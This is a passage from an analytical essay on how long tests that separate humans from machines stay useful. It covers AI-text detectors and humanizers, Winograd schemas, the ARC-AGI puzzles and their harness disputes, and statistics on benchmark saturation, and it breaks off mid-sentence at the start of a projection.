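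Zero false positives in 495 passages is impressive, but even if the passages were fully independent, the result would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%, or some 450 false accusations at a university the size of Vanderbilt. The passages also came from published work, which a detector's makers may have used as examples of human writing during training. *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud* (Whitcomb, 2026) discusses the same worry about a test in which Pangram flagged none of 150 older articles from the *Pan African Review*.

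Detectors that rely on perplexity can mistake well-known human writing for machine text, because a language model predicts passages from its own training data unusually well. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) reports that the science blogger Janelle Shane tested excerpts from her 2019 book in late 2022, and one detector labeled a passage machine-written with 98.7% confidence.

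Seth Layton, Patrick Traynor and colleagues at the University of Florida judged detectors much more harshly than Epoch AI did. They presented their study at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. According to the university's *Watching the detectors* (2026), they collected about 6,000 papers submitted to leading security conferences before ChatGPT existed, had language models write a counterpart to each, and ran both sets through the five most popular commercial detectors.

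The five detectors had false positive rates from 0.05% to 68.6%, which on 6,000 human-written papers amounts to between 3 and more than 4,100 false accusations. They missed between 0.3% and 99.6% of machine-written papers. Two of them did well at first, but their reliability fell sharply when the language model used a more complex vocabulary. Traynor concluded that "we really can't use them to adjudicate these decisions".

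The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that some detectors separate ordinary machine text from human text very well, and that a modest change in how the model writes makes them less accurate. Scientific prose, the only genre in the Florida study, was also where the detectors in Epoch AI's study did worst. In the 2023 study, richer vocabulary made non-native speakers' essays look more human to detectors, and in the Florida study it did the same for machine-written papers. Some commercial detectors evidently still depended on how predictable the words were.

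The wide ranges are also a reason not to judge a detector by one kind of error. A detector that never flagged anything would have no false positives but would miss all machine-written text. When the Authors Guild, which represents American writers, tested detectors only on human writing, some made no mistakes. The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* rightly notes that this shows little about how much machine text they would catch.

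### Detectors as training signals

Anyone who can see a detector's scores can use them as the reward in reinforcement learning to train a tool that rewrites passages so that they score as human. A company that sells a detector to the public can't easily prevent this, because customers have to see the scores. *DoPE* notes that several detector firms also sell "humanizers", tools that rewrite machine text so that it passes as human.

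In *DAMAGE* (2025), Masrour, Emi and Spero studied 19 humanizers and paraphrasing tools. All three work for Pangram Labs, which makes the Pangram detector, so they had a commercial interest in the outcome. They measured how well several detectors recognised machine-written student essays before and after rewriting, then retrained their own detector.

To do this, they put both human and machine texts through the better rewriting tools and kept the original labels. A human essay still counted as human after rewriting, so the detector had to learn to ignore the tool's traces and look for remaining signs of the original author. Rewritten text made up less than 1% of the training data. They also ran the detector on a large body of human writing and added its false positives to the training data, along with machine texts on the same topics.

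The table gives the results at each detector's normal threshold.

| Detector | Machine essays caught | Rewritten machine essays caught | Human essays flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 95.6% | 34.5% | 1.5% |
| Binoculars (open-source) | 94.4% | 29.7% | 5.4% |
| Pangram Labs, before retraining | 100% | 73.1% | 0.3% |
| Pangram Labs, after retraining | 100% | 97.5% | 3.4% |

A competitor's claim that GPTZero performed poorly has independent support. Jabarian and Imas found that GPTZero missed about half of humanized texts, while Pangram performed well, according to Tech & Learning's *Some AI Detection Tools Work Well, Others Fail, Says New Research*.

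Retraining also raised the false positive rate, shown in the last column, which matters as much as the rise in detection from 73% to 97%. If all 100 machine essays in the earlier example of 1,000 had been through a humanizer, the detector would make 73 correct accusations and 2 or 3 false ones before retraining. After retraining, it would make 97 correct accusations and about 31 false ones, so nearly a quarter of the accused students would be innocent.

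Part of the improvement therefore came from the detector flagging text as machine-written more readily. When Masrour and colleagues set both versions to a 5% false positive rate, the old one caught 95.7% of rewritten essays and the new one 98.3%. Retraining helped much less than it appeared to at the normal thresholds. Including the cruder rewriting tools in the training data raised the false positive rate further, to 6%.

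They also trained a rewriting tool to evade their detector, using examples that had slipped past it. The detector still caught 93.2% of the tool's output. Rewriting also lowered the text's quality, since a language model asked to choose the more fluent of two versions preferred the rewritten one only 14% of the time. These results are encouraging for detectors, but they come from a single round against an attacker that the defenders had designed. A determined opponent could keep training after each failure, and the experiment doesn't show how well the detector would do then.

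*Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (2026) argues that the contest between detection and evasion ends in a loop where "defenders are always one step behind attackers". The DAMAGE results are evidence against that "always". At a 5% false positive rate, the older Pangram detector caught more than 95% of rewritten essays without having seen humanized text in training, so a detector can sometimes generalise to an evasion method its makers did not prepare for. Watermarks fared worse in the same study. After paraphrasing, the detector for SynthID, Google's watermark, caught 5.4% of marked texts at the same false positive rate, about as many as it would catch by flagging texts at random.

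### Whether the gate has fallen

Detectors work better on plain machine text of a few hundred words than they did in 2023, even though the models are now far stronger. OpenAI's classifier lasted only six months, but detection has continued because companies keep releasing new versions. According to *one pager brief on pangram labs*, the detector from the DAMAGE study was out of date by July 2026. Detectors are more like antivirus software than the distorted words of the early CAPTCHA, since each version works for a limited time and then needs replacing.

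Detectors miss some machine-written text when people try to evade them. Letting through 10% of attempts would make a CAPTCHA useless because a bot can retry without limit, but a student submits an essay only once and may be punished if caught, so a 90% chance of detection can still deter cheating. That advantage disappears if the student can retry by checking drafts on the same detector first. Sadasivan and colleagues found that five queries were enough to get past most of the detectors they tried.

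Nobody can measure how much machine-written text detectors miss in practice. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found low false positive rates for Pangram and GPTZero but could not estimate how many machine-written applications they missed, because an undetected one looks the same as an honest one. If a new humanizer defeated a detector, a university would see fewer flags and might conclude that fewer students were submitting machine-written work.

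Keeping detectors up to date may also get harder for reasons that have little to do with evasion. Epoch AI, the Florida researchers and Masrour and colleagues all took their human samples from before or around the arrival of ChatGPT, because that was the only way to be sure people had written them. People's writing has started to change since then. Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter whose work a client's detectors had flagged, told NPR that she now avoids dashes and certain words, and sometimes leaves out commas on purpose. Other people may be picking up the style of the chatbots they use every day. False positive rates measured on old prose will gradually become less reliable for new prose.

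It is also becoming less clear what counts as machine-written text. One writer asks a model only to correct the grammar, another writes every sentence from a model's outline, and a third completely rewrites a model's draft. A university may allow AI-assisted essays and forbid fully AI-generated ones, but commercial detectors often flag both at high rates, according to *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026). Some detectors can recognise mixed work. In a June 2026 study of 160 academic papers described by NPR, Pangram identified AI use in 37 of the 40 papers that combined human and machine text. But correctly detecting AI use does not establish whether a student broke a rule.

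A teacher who suspects a text is machine-written can ask the student to explain the argument or apply it to a new example, or can move the work into a supervised exam. An editor with hundreds of submissions has no time for that. Neil Clarke, who publishes the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, had to close submissions temporarily in February 2023 after their number doubled. He doesn't use detectors but thinks some could help editors who check the results, provided that a suspicion ends "in rejection, not an accusation". A quiet rejection still harms the writer, but less than a charge of fraud does, so an editor can accept more false positives than a university can. McGraw believes she lost a book proposal because of the flag, although the client told NPR that the decision was based on experience and fit.

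## Reasoning puzzles that people find easy

Researchers wrote Winograd schemas and ARC puzzles to expose an ability that machines lacked, not to decide who could open an e-mail account or pass a course. Other researchers then tried to build programs that had it. Their results are public, so we know fairly well when programs beat these tests, but it is harder to tell what those programs had learned.

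### Pronouns and common sense

In 1972, the computer scientist Terry Winograd used this example in his thesis: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Readers take "they" to mean the councilmen. If we replace "feared" with "advocated", "they" means the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both sentences, so readers must be using something else, presumably their knowledge of why a council might refuse a permit.

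Hector Levesque proposed in 2010 that researchers should test machines on such pairs, which he called Winograd schemas. The two sentences may differ by only a word or two, and the change must reverse the answer. Levesque also excluded sentences that gave the answer away. "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" doesn't qualify, since pills can't be pregnant. Neither does a sentence in which a racecar passes a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) tell the history of the test in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*.

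The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. A program that always picks the noun nearest the pronoun would get one sentence in each pair right and the other wrong. It therefore averages 50%, no better than guessing, while people score around 95%.

Good schemas were hard to write. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of them, produced three an hour, and the set that researchers usually report on has only 273 sentences. The first and only contest, in 2016, had a preliminary round of 60 pronoun problems taken from existing texts, which were not strictly Winograd schemas. The best of six programs got 58% of them right. Most of the other entrants had given their programs only the facts needed for the published examples, and those programs did no better than chance on new ones.

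In 2011, the researcher Ed Hovy said that a smart graduate student could probably work out how to solve the challenge. In 2018, language models still did no better on a version of the test than a program that always gives the most common answer. Kocijan, then a graduate student, and his co-workers reached 72.5% on the 273 sentences in May 2019, and another team reached 90.1% that November. Both teams took an existing language model and trained it further on pronoun problems.

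Kocijan wrote the post-mortem with colleagues including Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who had helped to develop the challenge. They conclude that a score of 90% did not demonstrate common sense. People use common sense to understand the pronouns in the schemas, and the designers had assumed that a machine would have to do the same. Kocijan and his colleagues also admit that the schemas cover common sense very unevenly. For instance, only one depends on what one person knows about another's beliefs. The designers had considered asking programs to explain their answers, but decided against it because nobody knew how to mark the explanations.

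The post-mortem describes the language models of 2022 as often giving nonsensical answers, which is a poor description of the models of 2026. Its argument about 2019 doesn't depend on this evidence, because a program could get 90% of these pronouns right and still fail at most other things that require common sense.

### The shortcuts that WinoGrande tried to remove

Simple word associations, which Levesque had tried to exclude as clues, can't account for the 2019 programs' score of 90%. Other researchers found that such associations were enough to solve 37 of the 273 sentences. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired, and people talk about repairing roofs much more often than trees. A program that solved all 37 this way and guessed the rest would score only about 57%.

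A second kind of shortcut is hard to see in any single sentence. Writers repeat patterns without noticing, and a program trained on thousands of their sentences can learn those patterns. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a monkey that loved the balls but ignored the blocks because he found "them" exciting. A program can pick the balls by matching the positive word "exciting" to "loved", without knowing anything about monkeys or toys.

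The researchers paid online workers to write about 77,000 questions in the style of Winograd schemas, and kept the 53,000 on which other workers agreed. They used 6,000 of these to tune a language model called RoBERTa, which then converted each remaining question into a list of numbers. They trained 64 very simple programs on random samples of those lists. If these programs could usually predict the answer to a question from its numbers alone, the question probably contained a shortcut. The researchers removed up to 500 of the most predictable questions and repeated the process with the rest until few predictable ones were left. This reduced about 47,000 questions to 12,282.

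People scored 94.0% on the filtered test, while the best programs scored between 59.4% and 79.1%, depending on how many training questions they had seen. This suggests that shortcuts had inflated earlier scores, but the gap is partly a product of the filter. RoBERTa, which supplied the numbers used for filtering, was also among the models that then did badly. A low score by the model used in the selection is weaker evidence about machines in general, as with the 2026 CAPTCHAs whose designers kept only the puzzles that Gemini failed.

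What counts as a shortcut is also debatable. Knowing that people enjoy exciting things is arguably a small piece of common sense, and a person might solve the monkey question the same way. Kocijan and colleagues make a different criticism of WinoGrande, that many of its questions are badly written and don't meet Levesque's conditions. About a third of the filtered questions had lost their twin, so cruder rules of thumb were no longer guaranteed to score 50% on them.

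WinoGrande also helped end the usefulness of the test it was meant to improve. Sakaguchi and colleagues reached the 90.1% score of November 2019 by training their model on WinoGrande. A large set of new questions makes a harder test, but it also gives developers the data they need to train for the old one.

### Measuring how quickly a system learns

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argued that a high score on any one task is little evidence of intelligence, because it can come from a great deal of knowledge or practice. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. By this definition, a program that needs millions of games to learn go is less intelligent than a person who plays as well after a few thousand, if both start with the same knowledge.

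The puzzles he published with the paper, now called ARC-AGI-1, are meant to require only knowledge that nearly everyone has, such as what an object is and how to count. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The answer counts only if every cell is right.

The following puzzle is much simpler than most, but solvers approach all of them in the same way:

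1. The first example turns a row of blue, red and green cells into a single red cell. The rule might be "always answer red", "take the second cell" or "take the middle cell".
2. The second example turns yellow, yellow, blue, yellow, yellow into a single blue cell. This rules out "always answer red". It also rules out "take the second cell", because the second cell is yellow.
3. "Take the middle cell" fits both examples. The new row is red, green, yellow, so the answer is a single green cell.

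Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers doesn't help, and two or three examples are far too few for ordinary machine learning. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average, but they aren't always right. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) cites an average human score of 64% on one public set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

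### Three versions

For the first few years, the best programs searched through combinations of hand-written operations, such as rotating a shape or filling in a colour, until they found one that fitted the examples. This approach won the 2020 contest. The best 2024 entry instead gave a neural network extra training on each new puzzle before it answered. It scored 53.5%, below the 85% needed for the $600,000 grand prize.

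In late 2024, a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76%, or 88% with more computation. o3 was one of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the newest language models of March 2026 still did badly on the 2019 puzzles when they had to answer without reasoning first, so more training data and larger models had evidently not been enough.

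ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the coloured grids but combined several rules in one puzzle, and people now needed about five minutes to solve each one. Chollet and his colleagues reported in May 2025 that o3 scored only 3%.

Both sets of puzzles give the solver all the information at the start. In the ARC-AGI-3 games of March 2026, the player has to explore to find it, and wasted moves sharply lower the score. If a good human player finishes a level in 10 moves and a program takes 20, the program gets (10/20)², or 25%, for that level. The software stops a program that takes five times as many moves as a person, so even the slowest finish scores about 4%. The best model at launch scored 0.5%, so it finished at most about an eighth of the levels, with later levels counting for more.

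The table lists notable scores by date. The scores for July to November 2026 come from ARC Prize's *Results*, and the standard-setup figures in brackets come from its other reports.

| Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 20% (contest winner) | – | – |
| Late 2024 | 88% (o3, pre-release) | – | – |
| May 2025 | – | 3% (o3) | – |
| December 2025 | – | 37.6% (Claude Opus 4.5) | – |
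| March 2026 | – | – | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| July 2026 | 97.5% (GPT-5.6) | 92.5% (GPT-5.6) | 30.2% (Claude Opus 5) |
| September 2026 | 98.5% (GPT-6) | 95.0% (GPT-6) | 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra; standard setup 62.7%) |
| November 2026 | 98.5% (GPT-6.2) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2) | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra; standard setup 70.3%) |

AI systems solved the puzzles slightly before any team reached the score required for the contest's grand prize. Contest entries have to run without internet access on limited hardware, so teams can't just pass the puzzles to a large commercial model. The best entry of 2025 solved 24% of the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. On 4 December 2026, ARC Prize announced that four teams had passed 85%, led by Yi-Chia Chen with 91.25%.

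*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a highly ranked system that scored 87.22% on the contest's public ranking of ARC-AGI-2 entries using only four graphics cards. Frieder started with a freely available language model and compressed it to run on those cards. Several copies of the model independently wrote and tested a small program for each puzzle, and another step checked and revised their answers. Frieder attributes the score to many small improvements rather than any single idea.

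### Two setups for the same games

GPT-6.2 scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness, the software around the model, and 100% with another. After every move, the harness shows the model the new state of the game and whatever the harness has stored from earlier moves.

The standard harness stores the model's visible replies, where it can leave itself notes, but discards its private reasoning after each move. According to IT之家's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), it also drops the oldest messages once the conversation exceeds 175,000 characters. The model then has to repeatedly work out what it was trying to do from its notes. The adapted harness keeps the private reasoning between moves and summarises old messages instead of dropping them.

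| Model | Standard setup | Best published score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

In November, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported a score of 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard setup, slightly below the figure in the December contest report. The top model also depends on the setup, since Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard one and GPT-6.2 Astra leads on the adapted one.

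The dispute over which score is fair began in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly at simple puzzle games after solving longstanding open problems in mathematics. The model's official score was 7.8%. In OpenAI's own runs, it scored 13.3% with the standard harness and 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning and summarise old messages.

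In a reply quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted general settings that any customer can use, provided that developers report them along with the cost, but ruled out software made specifically for the test. An experiment in *ARC-AGI-3* supports this distinction. Researchers built a harness after studying three of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one other game but stayed at 0% on another. The harness evidently contained strategies that suited some games and didn't make the model better at unfamiliar games in general.

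The adapted setup seems fairer for comparing models with people, because a human player remembers why they made the last move. The standard setup has the advantage of treating every developer's model alike. Some of the confusion came from comparing scores across the two setups. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on the adapted setup with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard one. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup, which is still a very large improvement in two months.

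It isn't entirely clear why the adapted harness helps so much. ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra with its reasoning setting at "none", and the adapted harness still raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%. Keeping private reasoning shouldn't matter much when there is little or none to keep, so the handling of old messages may account for much of the gain. Anyone who saw only the standard score would have seriously underestimated the model, much as a tester in 2025 would have underestimated GPT-4.5 by running the Turing test without its persona.

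### Did "easy for people" buy any time?

Unlike puzzles that people find easy, FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems that nearly everyone fails. The best model scored about 5% when Epoch AI released it in July 2025. The Chinese technology site QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

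The same model scored 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2 that month. The best models had scored close to zero on both tests in spring and summer 2025, and little more than a year later a single model had nearly solved both. ARC-AGI-3 lasted less than six months on the adapted setup. In this period, at least, being easy for people did not visibly help a test last longer.

At first, the ARC puzzles probably tested an ability that language models didn't gain from reading more text, though that reading did help them on exams. ARC-AGI-1 remained unsolved for five years, while models became good at many kinds of exam. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) notes that models that did very well on MMLU initially scored below 20% on ARC-AGI-2.

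Reasoning models removed much of this difference. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that these models can master a field if they know enough about it and have a reliable way to check answers. Mathematics problems and grid puzzles can both meet these conditions, even though they seem different to us. This explanation fits the dates well, but it rests on very few tests.

### What a solved puzzle proves

When machines solve a version of ARC, Chollet and his colleagues conclude only that one gap between machines and people has closed, and that there may be others. In their view, the results on the first two versions showed that reasoning models had arrived, well before those models became useful for programming and other work.

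ARC Prize applies the same logic to the third version of the test. It calls GPT-6 Astra's result meaningful progress but says it is "not claiming that it is AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Unlike many real tasks, the test's games have fixed rules and definite goals.

The result did refute the designers' expectation that models might learn to finish the games but would need many more moves than people, because people explore more efficiently. With the adapted harness, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. By the designers' own measure, it learned more efficiently than people. But its best run cost about $340 a game, while the foundation paid its human players about $13 per attempt, plus $5 for each game they completed.

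A more basic criticism is that a right answer doesn't show how the solver found it. Beger and colleagues asked three reasoning models from 2025 to state the rule behind each answer on ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler ARC-style puzzles. Given the grids as text, o3 solved 77.1% of the puzzles, while people who saw pictures solved 73.0%. But even the best models described the intended idea considerably less often than people did.

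The earlier puzzle with the middle cell shows how this can happen. Models usually receive the grids as numbers, with blue as 1, red as 2, green as 3 and yellow as 4. Claude Sonnet 4 solved a similar puzzle with a rule that, in effect, finds the numbers that occur least often and takes the second smallest, or the only one if there is just one. This rule correctly gives red, blue and green for the three rows above. But for a row of green, blue and red, it gives red, although the middle cell is blue.

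In this case the score made the model look better than it was, but when the models received pictures instead of numbers, their scores made them look worse. o3 solved only 5.6% of the puzzles, or 29.2% when it could write and run programs, yet a substantial share of the models' stated rules were the intended ones. They had understood many puzzles but failed to produce the grid. All three models are now more than a year old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones, but inferring understanding from a score is still a problem.

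*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that the series may measure skill at one class of puzzle, not general intelligence. The 2026 contest gives this objection some support, because a network too small for anyone to call generally intelligent scored nearly as high as the best commercial model had a year earlier, though not on the same puzzles. The network had only 76 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), was trained from scratch, and scored 35.69% on the public ranking for ARC-AGI-2.

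The objection is weaker for ARC-AGI-3. Its designers made the hidden games different from the public ones, so practice on the public set should help less. Marcus, who also co-wrote the Winograd post-mortem, accepts that GPT-6 Astra built symbolic models of the games, and he had long argued that AI would need such models. For him, the key question is how robust this ability is outside the games, which can't be answered by testing on more games of the same kind.

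ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, is supposed to test whether machines can come up with original ideas. Most people find that hard too. If the designers keep their promise to make every version easy for humans, they will have to find a kind of invention that ordinary people can manage in a few minutes but the best models can't.

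## How long such tests last, and how to project it

Whether ARC-AGI-4 lasts months or years will depend partly on what people count as its end. That could be the date a machine first passes, the date passing becomes cheap enough to matter, or the date the test stops separating humans from machines. These dates can be ten years apart for the same test.

### Choosing an end point

Distorted text has a long enough history to show all three dates. Mori and Malik's program was the first to pass, by 2003, but most websites other than Yahoo! could ignore it because their tests looked different. Passing became easy enough to matter by 2011, when a single program broke the tests of 13 popular sites. Distorted text stopped separating humans from machines around 2013, when Google's neural network read even the hardest version almost without error. Counting from 2000, distorted text lasted about 3, 11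 or 13 years, depending on which date is used.

A website owner should care most about when a model can pass a test cheaply compared with the alternatives, such as hiring a person. Models could already pass the 27 puzzle families of February 2026 occasionally when they were published, so their lifetime was zero by the first end point. But hiring a person was still far cheaper than using a model, and the puzzles still separated people from models very well.

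A benchmark has to separate models from each other, and it can stop doing so if all the leading models are stuck at the same low score, even while people still score far higher.

### Lifetimes so far

The table gives one lifetime for each of the main human-only tests, using the end point for which the evidence is best.

| Test | First use | End point | Reached | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo!'s distorted word | 2000 | Program passes 80% of the time | 2003 | about 3 years |
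| Asirra (cats and dogs) | 2007 | Program passes 10% of the time | 2008 | about 1 year |
| reCAPTCHA's distorted text | 2007 | Program reads 99.8% | 2013 | about 6 years |
| Google's photo grids | 2014 | Program passes 70% of the time | 2016 | about 2 years |
| 27 puzzle families aimed at agents | February 2026 | Model passes half the time | not reached at publication, the last measurement | unfinished, 0 years or more |
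| Loebner Prize, main prize | 1991 | Prize won | not reached by 2019, when the contest ended | unfinished, over 28 years |
| Five-minute Turing test, any topic | 2014 | Half of interrogators fooled | 2025 | about 11 years |
| OpenAI's text detector | January 2023 | Withdrawn for low accuracy | July 2023 | 6 months |
| Pangram, on plain machine text | 2025 | Frequent errors | not reached by mid-2026 | unfinished, about 1 year or more |
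| Winograd schemas | 2010 | 90% correct | 2019 | about 9 years |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 85% correct | late 2024 | about 5 years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 85% correct | July 2026 or earlier | at most 16 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Score of 85% | September 2026 | under 6 months |

Several of these figures would change a lot under another reasonable counting rule. The September date for ARC-AGI-3 comes from the adapted setup. On the standard setup, the best score in early December was 81.2%, so by the same 85% rule the test was still unfinished after eight months. The Turing test's 11 years are counted from the 2014 Reading contest, the earliest one in the format the table uses. Counting from Turing's 1950 article would give 75 years, though for most of that time nobody was running the test.

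The three unfinished rows are censored observations, meaning that we know how long each test has lasted so far but not how long it will last in total. Leaving them out would bias the average downwards, because the longest-lived tests are the most likely to be unfinished. In the same way, estimating life expectancy from the death certificates of people born since 1990 would give too low a figure.

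The ten finished lifetimes average 3.9 years, with a median of 2.5. A simple way to include the unfinished ones is to add up the years that each test held and divide by the number of tests that ended. This gives 68 years divided by 10, or 6.8 years. The method assumes that a test is equally likely to fail in any year of its life, which is doubtful here. Nearly all of the increase comes from the Loebner Prize, which shows how much one unfinished case can matter in a list this short.

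Unfinished observations also distort comparisons between old and new tests. A test that first appeared in March 2025 has a finished lifetime by December 2026 only if it fell in less than 21 months. The finished lifetimes of recent tests will therefore be short, even if tests fall no faster than they used to. ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 did fall quickly, but showing that lifetimes in general are shrinking would require counting the recent tests that still hold.

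People who build benchmarks also think the tests are short-lived. On a podcast by Epoch AI, the host said that most benchmarks now saturate within months and very good ones within a year or two. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, gave GPQA as an example of one that did well. GPQA was finished at the end of 2023, and in Burnham's view it was only really saturated two years later, even though reasoning models had arrived in between. By contrast, models could already do many of the early tasks in MirrorCode before it came out, said Tom Adamczewski, who was developing it. MirrorCode asks a model to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code.

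### Measuring saturation in 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues provide the most systematic evidence on how benchmarks lose their ability to distinguish between models. They found that 29 of 60 benchmarks were saturated. They started with benchmarks that large AI developers use in their own reports, added some from widely cited papers, and kept the text-only ones with reasonably current results. The sample includes ARC-AGI and WinoGrande but is mostly exams and coding or language tasks.

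For each benchmark they took the scores of the top five models. Call the best score s₁, the fifth-best s₅ and the number of questions n. The first step is to estimate how large a gap between the two scores could arise by chance:

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

The usual formula for this standard error divides by n. Akhtar and colleagues divide by √n, which they call the effective sample size, because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise look unsaturated almost automatically. They then express the gap as a multiple of the standard error and convert it to an index between 0 and 1:

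R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

If the top five models all have the same score, R is 0 and S is 1. As the gap grows compared with the noise, S falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high if S is at least 0.7, and very high if it is at least 0.9. Of the 29 saturated benchmarks, 14 were in the very high group.

Suppose a benchmark has 400 questions, the best model scores 0.95 and the fifth-best scores 0.90. The table shows the index calculated with the effective sample size and with the full sample size.

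| | Effective sample size, √400 = 20 | Full sample size, 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the gap | 0.083 | 0.019 |
| R, for a gap of 0.05 | 0.60 | 2.70 |
| S | 0.70 | 0.0007 |

With the effective sample size, the benchmark is on the border of high saturation. With the full sample, the same scores put it in the lowest of five bands, and the best model's lead over the fifth would be statistically significant on an ordinary test. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full sample for all 60 benchmarks, the ranking from least to most saturated hardly changed, but only 11 stayed in the same band. The figure of 29 therefore depends heavily on the square root. The full sample would give a lower count, because a larger effective sample can only lower S.

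The index also doesn't depend on how high the scores are. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark stagnant, rather than saturated, when the top models are indistinguishable but still far from the ceiling. But their formula uses the best score so far as the ceiling, so the index is the same in both cases. LiveBench, whose makers regularly replace its questions, has an index of 0.99 although the best models score only about 79%. A stagnant benchmark can become useful again when a new kind of model appears; Akhtar and colleagues give ARC-AGI-1 as an example in their conference slides. By this definition, a test can stop separating the top models and later separate them again, so any single date for its end is somewhat arbitrary.

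### Age, secrecy and size

Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. Akhtar and colleagues call this trend modest and not statistically significant, although their abstract says without qualification that saturation rates increase with age. However, in a statistical model that considered all the properties together, age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI evaluation, calls the raw trend suggestive but not evidence of a law of benchmark ageing, which seems right.

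The 42.9% is more striking than the trend. If that many benchmarks saturate within two years, and the share is only about 12 percentage points higher after five, then either benchmarks tend to saturate early or not at all, or newer ones saturate faster than older ones did. We can't tell which from a single snapshot. The sample required current results for several models, so it may also be missing old benchmarks that saturated and were then abandoned, which would make the saturation rate among old benchmarks look lower than it was.

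Many designers keep their questions secret so that developers can't train on them. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks and advise designers not to rely on secrecy alone. The advice may be sound, but they had only four private benchmarks, so the comparison could have missed a very large benefit from secrecy. If two of the four were saturated, for example, the true saturation rate for private benchmarks could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%.

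Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because the index's formula includes n. More questions make small differences between models easier to see, but they don't make the questions harder, so a website that wants to keep programs out gains nothing from this kind of longevity.

Akhtar and colleagues also found that benchmarks written by experts held up better than crowdsourced ones of similar age. They named ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult language tasks, as two that remained unsaturated despite long exposure. The ARC-AGI example was soon out of date, because by July 2026 GPT-5.6 had nearly solved both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Top scores alone aren't enough to calculate the index, but a test on which the best model gets 97.5% has very little room left to separate models. ARC-AGI is therefore better evidence of a late breakthrough than of lasting resistance.

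### Flat curves that suddenly rise

Late breakthroughs were already common before chatbots. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) collected results for 3,765 benchmarks in language processing and computer vision from Papers With Code, a website that gathered published scores. Only about half had results from at least three dates, which means many benchmarks fell out of use before anyone could estimate how long they would last.

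For 654 benchmarks with a longer record, they traced how the best result on each measure changed over time. This gave 1,079 curves, because some benchmarks report more than one measure, and a program sorted them by shape. The best result improved fairly steadily in 43% of the curves, rose early and then levelled off in 35%, and stayed nearly flat for a long time before rising sharply in the remaining 22%.

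The levelling-off group includes benchmarks that were solved and benchmarks where researchers lost interest or ran out of ideas. Ott and colleagues couldn't systematically distinguish solved benchmarks from neglected ones, because they measured each curve against the best result so far rather than a perfect score. They also required at least five record results spread over at least a year, which excludes any benchmark that was solved within months. Their data end in 2022, so we can infer little about current models from the percentages.

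Still, more than a fifth of these curves would have misled anyone who extrapolated from the flat part. A human-only test is especially likely to start out flat, since its designers choose tasks on which machines score close to zero.

### A projection that missed

A slightly better method is to use the rate of progress on a similar test that machines have already passed. Percentages are hard to extrapolate because they can't go above 100 and tend to change slowly near 0 and 100, so forecasters often convert a score p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at 50%, about −4.6 at 1% and about +4.6 at 99%. A steady rise in log-odds corresponds to an S-shaped curve in the percentage.

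Here is how the calculation goes for ARC-AGI-3, with the rate taken from ARC-AGI-2:

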